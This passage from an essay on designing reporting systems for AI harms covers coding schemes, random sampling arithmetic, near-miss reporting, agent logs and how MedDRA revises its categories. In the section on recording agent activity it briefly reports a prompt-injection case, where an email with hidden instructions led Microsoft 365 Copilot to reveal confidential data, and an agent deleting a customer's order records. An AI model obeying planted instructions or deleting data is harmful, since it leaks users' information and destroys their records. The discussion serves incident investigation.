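Later fields use existing lists of harms and flaws, which other organizations can replace because the code is open source. A reporter can send the same report to several developers and databases at once. By default, though, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so recipients will notice a pattern only if one of them gets enough similar reports or several pool theirs. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the system attracts more reports or speeds up triage. They also designed it mainly with experts, and someone like Martin's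 sister may find it harder to use.

### Allow several codes

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, allows only one "impact layer" per incident, depending on whether the harm arises in the system's own behavior, in people's interaction with it, or in wider systems such as the labor market. Martin's case fits the first two, because the chatbot made false statements and he relied on it too much. Using one code per incident makes the totals add up, but it leaves half of his case out of the data.

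In MedDRA, the dictionary used for drug side effects, a term can belong to several of the 27 broadest classes, but only one of them is primary. Analysts can count by primary class without counting anything twice and still find the term when they search its other classes. A regulator could do the same with complaints, using one primary code for routing and totals and additional codes for searches.

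Additional codes reduce dilution, but not by much. In the earlier example with five categories receiving 400 complaints a week each, a new harm had to add 300 complaints to set off all five alarms. If everyone chose two headings, each category would receive 800 complaints a week, plus two-fifths of the complaints about the new harm. Three standard deviations would be 3 × √800 ≈ 85, so the new harm would have to add about 85 / 0.4 ≈ 212 complaints to set off the alarms.

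The larger benefit may be that coders no longer have to choose between two true descriptions. The manufacturers who coded a faulty ultrasound probe as "poor quality image" could have added "defective component". Each report will take more work, though, and some people will skip the optional codes.

### Let software decline to choose

The test with bird photographs gives a rough idea of how much staff time it takes to have a person read doubtful reports. Suppose an agency receives 48,000 complaints a year, of which 100 concern a new harm, and its program rejects 24% of the familiar complaints and 84% of the unfamiliar ones, as in that test. Staff would have to read about 11,600 complaints, which would take 97 hours at half a minute each. These would include 84 of the 100 complaints about the new harm, while a random sample of the same size would include about 24.

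Complaints may be harder to tell apart than birds, and the 16 that the program accepted would probably be those that most resembled an old problem. So an agency shouldn't rely on abstention alone, but should also keep any label that a language model invents, such as "voice cloning", in a separate field. That would keep the official database tidy, and staff could review the invented labels once a month.

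### Read "Other" every week

A person who reads the complaints in "Other" can notice a new harm from far fewer complaints than an alarm based on the category's size. In the earlier example, where "Other" received 25 complaints a week and one in five people reporting a new harm chose it, the alarm would go off only if about 80 people complained about the harm in one week. Reading all 25 complaints takes about 12 minutes. If the reader notices a pattern after three similar complaints, only about 15 people need to have reported the harm, and their complaints can be spread over several months if the reader keeps notes.

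Reading the complaints in "Other" takes longer as the category grows, however, and at 400 a week it takes more than three hours. An agency could limit the size of "Other" and create a new heading for the most common subject in it whenever it exceeds that limit. None of this helps when a menu has no "Other", like the one for Dana's checking account.

### Read a random sample of all reports

A random sample can include any report, whatever its code. If a share p of reports concern a particular harm, the chance that a sample of n reports contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that has to be 5%, so

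n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If p is 1 in 1,000, staff need to read about 3,000 reports.

One strange report rarely looks like a pattern, however. Suppose a reader notices only after the third. The number of cases in the sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = np, and the chance of seeing fewer than three is

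e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

The chance of seeing fewer than three cases is 5% when the expected number of cases, λ, is 6.3. If p is the share of reports that describe the harm, staff need to read about 6.3/p reports to reach that number, or 6,300 when p is 1 in 1,000. This is about twice as many as they need to read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

| Share of reports about the harm | Reports to read for one case | For three cases | Hours for three cases |
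|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 630 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,300 | 53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63,000 | 525 |

The sample hardly needs to grow with the number of reports an agency receives, so a large agency can read a much smaller share of its reports. Reading 6,300 of the CFPB's 829,000 complaints in 2025 about products other than credit reporting would probably have revealed a harm reported in 829 of them. At an agency with 48,000 complaints, reading the same number would probably reveal a harm reported in 48. But if only five people had complained about a harm, that agency would have to read about four-fifths of its complaints for a 95% chance of seeing at least three of theirs.

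The calculation holds only if one person reads the whole sample and recognizes every case. If readers overlook half the cases, they need to read twice as many reports. If three people split the 6,300 reports and don't compare notes, the chance that at least one of them sees three cases falls from 95% to 73%. Sampling is also slow. If staff spread the reading over a year, the third case of a harm reported at a steady rate would turn up after nearly six months on average.

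A sample is useful even when it contains nothing new. If staff read 3,000 reports without finding a certain harm, they have good evidence that it makes up less than 1 in 1,000 reports. They can't infer such a limit from an alarm that hasn't gone off. They can also check the code on each report they read to see how often the codes are wrong.

### Accept near misses

In most safety incidents, nobody gets hurt. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

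Suppose a fault in an AI agent hurts one person and causes 300 near misses each year. Even if people report only 1% of the near misses, an agency will receive three reports, perhaps enough for a reader to notice the fault. If the agency accepts only reports of harm, it will receive at most one.

The main drawback is the volume of reports, especially if people use the system for ordinary product complaints. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could file incident reports themselves, which might capture near misses that no person saw, and says such a system would need to filter out floods of spurious reports. Like any other triage, that filter could miss new harms, because an unfamiliar report could look spurious.

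People also hesitate to report their own mistakes. The Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States addresses this by separating reports from punishment. NASA runs it instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to penalize anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs a similar system for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

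Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. AI failures also occur in many industries, so no single group of professionals sees most of them.

### Record what an AI agent did

Noticing a pattern is only useful if someone can then find its cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A database could give both crashes the same codes for harm and technical cause, although they need different repairs.

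The paper divides causes into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as a web page with hidden instructions; and "cognitive errors", such as misunderstanding a request. The last term describes behavior and doesn't imply that an agent has a human-like mind. To tell these causes apart, investigators need three kinds of information:

| Information | In the incident report | Kept by the developer for investigators |
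|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant parts, with private details removed | All inputs and outputs, including the model's written reasoning |
| System | Exact version, settings, links to public documentation | Training details and a log of changes |
| Tools | Name, version and what they let the agent do | What the agent did with them, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

The logs from the agent that deleted a customer's order records could show whether the instruction was ambiguous, whether the agent mistook the records for temporary files, or whether it had access it didn't need.

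Public information often isn't enough to explain why an AI system failed. In 2025, researchers discovered that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues couldn't determine from the public record whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

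Complete logs are expensive to store and contain private information, so the paper recommends keeping them for a limited time, and longer when an investigation requires it. It cites Anthropic's policy of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they violate its rules. Thirty days would often be too short to catch a new failure. Anthropic found the false police tip in its test records after 72 days. The paper also suggests keeping logs longer for agents in riskier settings, such as those that can make purchases, and that would be a sensible place to start.

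### Revise the list on a schedule

MedDRA shows that a large category scheme can change regularly. Its maintenance organization, the MSSO, publishes a new version every March 1 and September 1. Any user can request a change, and medical officers review each request. The MSSO's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022) lists 1,083 requests, of which the organization approved 871, or 80%. RegIntelHub, a trade newsletter, reports 1,042 approvals out of 1,380 requests for the March 2026 version.

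MedDRA has five levels, and most changes affect the lowest two, where the terms are most specific. Version 25.1 changed nothing above them. Even the 2026 version, which the newsletter calls a "complex change release", added only one heading at the middle level and none at the two highest. This lets the dictionary add new terms while its broad headings stay mostly the same. The CFPB could similarly put a code for copied voices under "Fraud or scam" without changing what that heading covers.

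Six months can still be too long to wait for new terms. The version of March 1, 2020 had none for COVID-19, so the MSSO published a special release with 68 in April and added 61 more in September. O'Hare and colleagues, who work for the organization, say that some national authorities were slow to adopt the new terms because their approval processes and readiness differed. COVID-19 was already widely known by April 2020, but a fast revision can't help people count a new harm until someone has noticed it.

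Changes to the upper levels of a category scheme make it harder to compare one year with another. The blog ePharmacovigilance reports that the 2016 version of MedDRA added a 27th class, "Product issues", and moved existing terms into it, mainly from "General disorders and administration site conditions". An analyst who compared the old class before and after the change could see fewer reports even if patients had the same problems.

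Some headings have had to be rearranged more than once. MedDRA's maintainers rearranged the terms for medication errors in March 2015. According to a presentation published by EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, the new arrangement forced people to distinguish errors from "product use issues", although some terms could describe either. For example, a doctor may give a drug to a patient of an "inappropriate age" by mistake or on purpose. In July 2016, the maintainers asked users to comment on another arrangement, and most supported it.

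An agency can make category updates less disruptive. Oracle's *What is a non-current term?* explains that its drug-safety software keeps retired MedDRA terms so that people can still find old reports, but doesn't allow them in new ones. The software can also convert old reports to a new version of MedDRA. Users can preview the affected cases first, but the conversion requires taking the system offline, according to Oracle's *Recode a MedDRA or MedDRA J dictionary*. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007) advises organizations that exchange reports to coordinate when they switch versions. Companies that pool several drug trials use one version for all of them so that the same side effect gets the same classification in each, according to Precision for Medicine's *When to up version your MedDRA and WHODrug dictionaries*.

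Old complaints can be converted automatically when each old code corresponds to one new code, but not when a category has to be split. If the CFPB created a heading for copied voices, the old code "Deposits and withdrawals" wouldn't distinguish Dana's complaint from thousands of ordinary ones. Someone would have to reread the narratives, though a language model could do most of the reading and staff could check a sample. If the agency kept the original code beside the new one, analysts could follow the old series without a break and also see how far back the new harm went.

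Revising categories does less damage in AI incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to compare AI incident data over time. Large changes to the categories will therefore disrupt less now than after regulators have spent ten years comparing annual totals.

### When narrow, fixed categories are better

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that a reporting system for AI should start with a short, precise list of serious events, mainly because broad criteria produce inconsistent reports and bury urgent ones under trivial ones. The agency can widen the list as it gains experience. California, for example, has amended its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers.

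This is convincing for mandatory reporting. A company that faces a penalty for staying silent needs to know exactly what it must report, and vague rules make evasion easier. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers exploited unclear requirements to withhold defect information from NHTSA.

But a precise rule can leave out cases that should be reported. Some states' laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches in which the encryption key was stolen too. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Thresholds also tend to favor harms that are easy to count. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that they accommodate deaths and property damage more readily than diffuse or cumulative harms, which makes a case like Martin's easy to leave out.

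Narrow categories work better when the harm is known and the agency wants to enforce a duty, compare companies or measure a trend. They also suit routing, reduce the work of reporting and give staff fewer false alarms. But they work poorly for discovering new harms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes it as an advantage of adverse event reporting that regulators don't have to specify the harms in advance, but a short list of reportable events gives up much of that advantage.

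Gailmard and colleagues recommend mandatory reports for a few serious events and voluntary reports for everything else. It may be best to run the two as separate systems. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both accountability and learning, because people who fear a penalty are less willing to volunteer information.

A reporting system can store a fixed code and a narrative in the same report, so the main extra work is reading the narratives. In one hour a week, a staff member could read 25 complaints from the "Other" category and 95 chosen at random. Over a year, the random ones alone would give a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases of any harm that makes up at least 1 in 800 reports.
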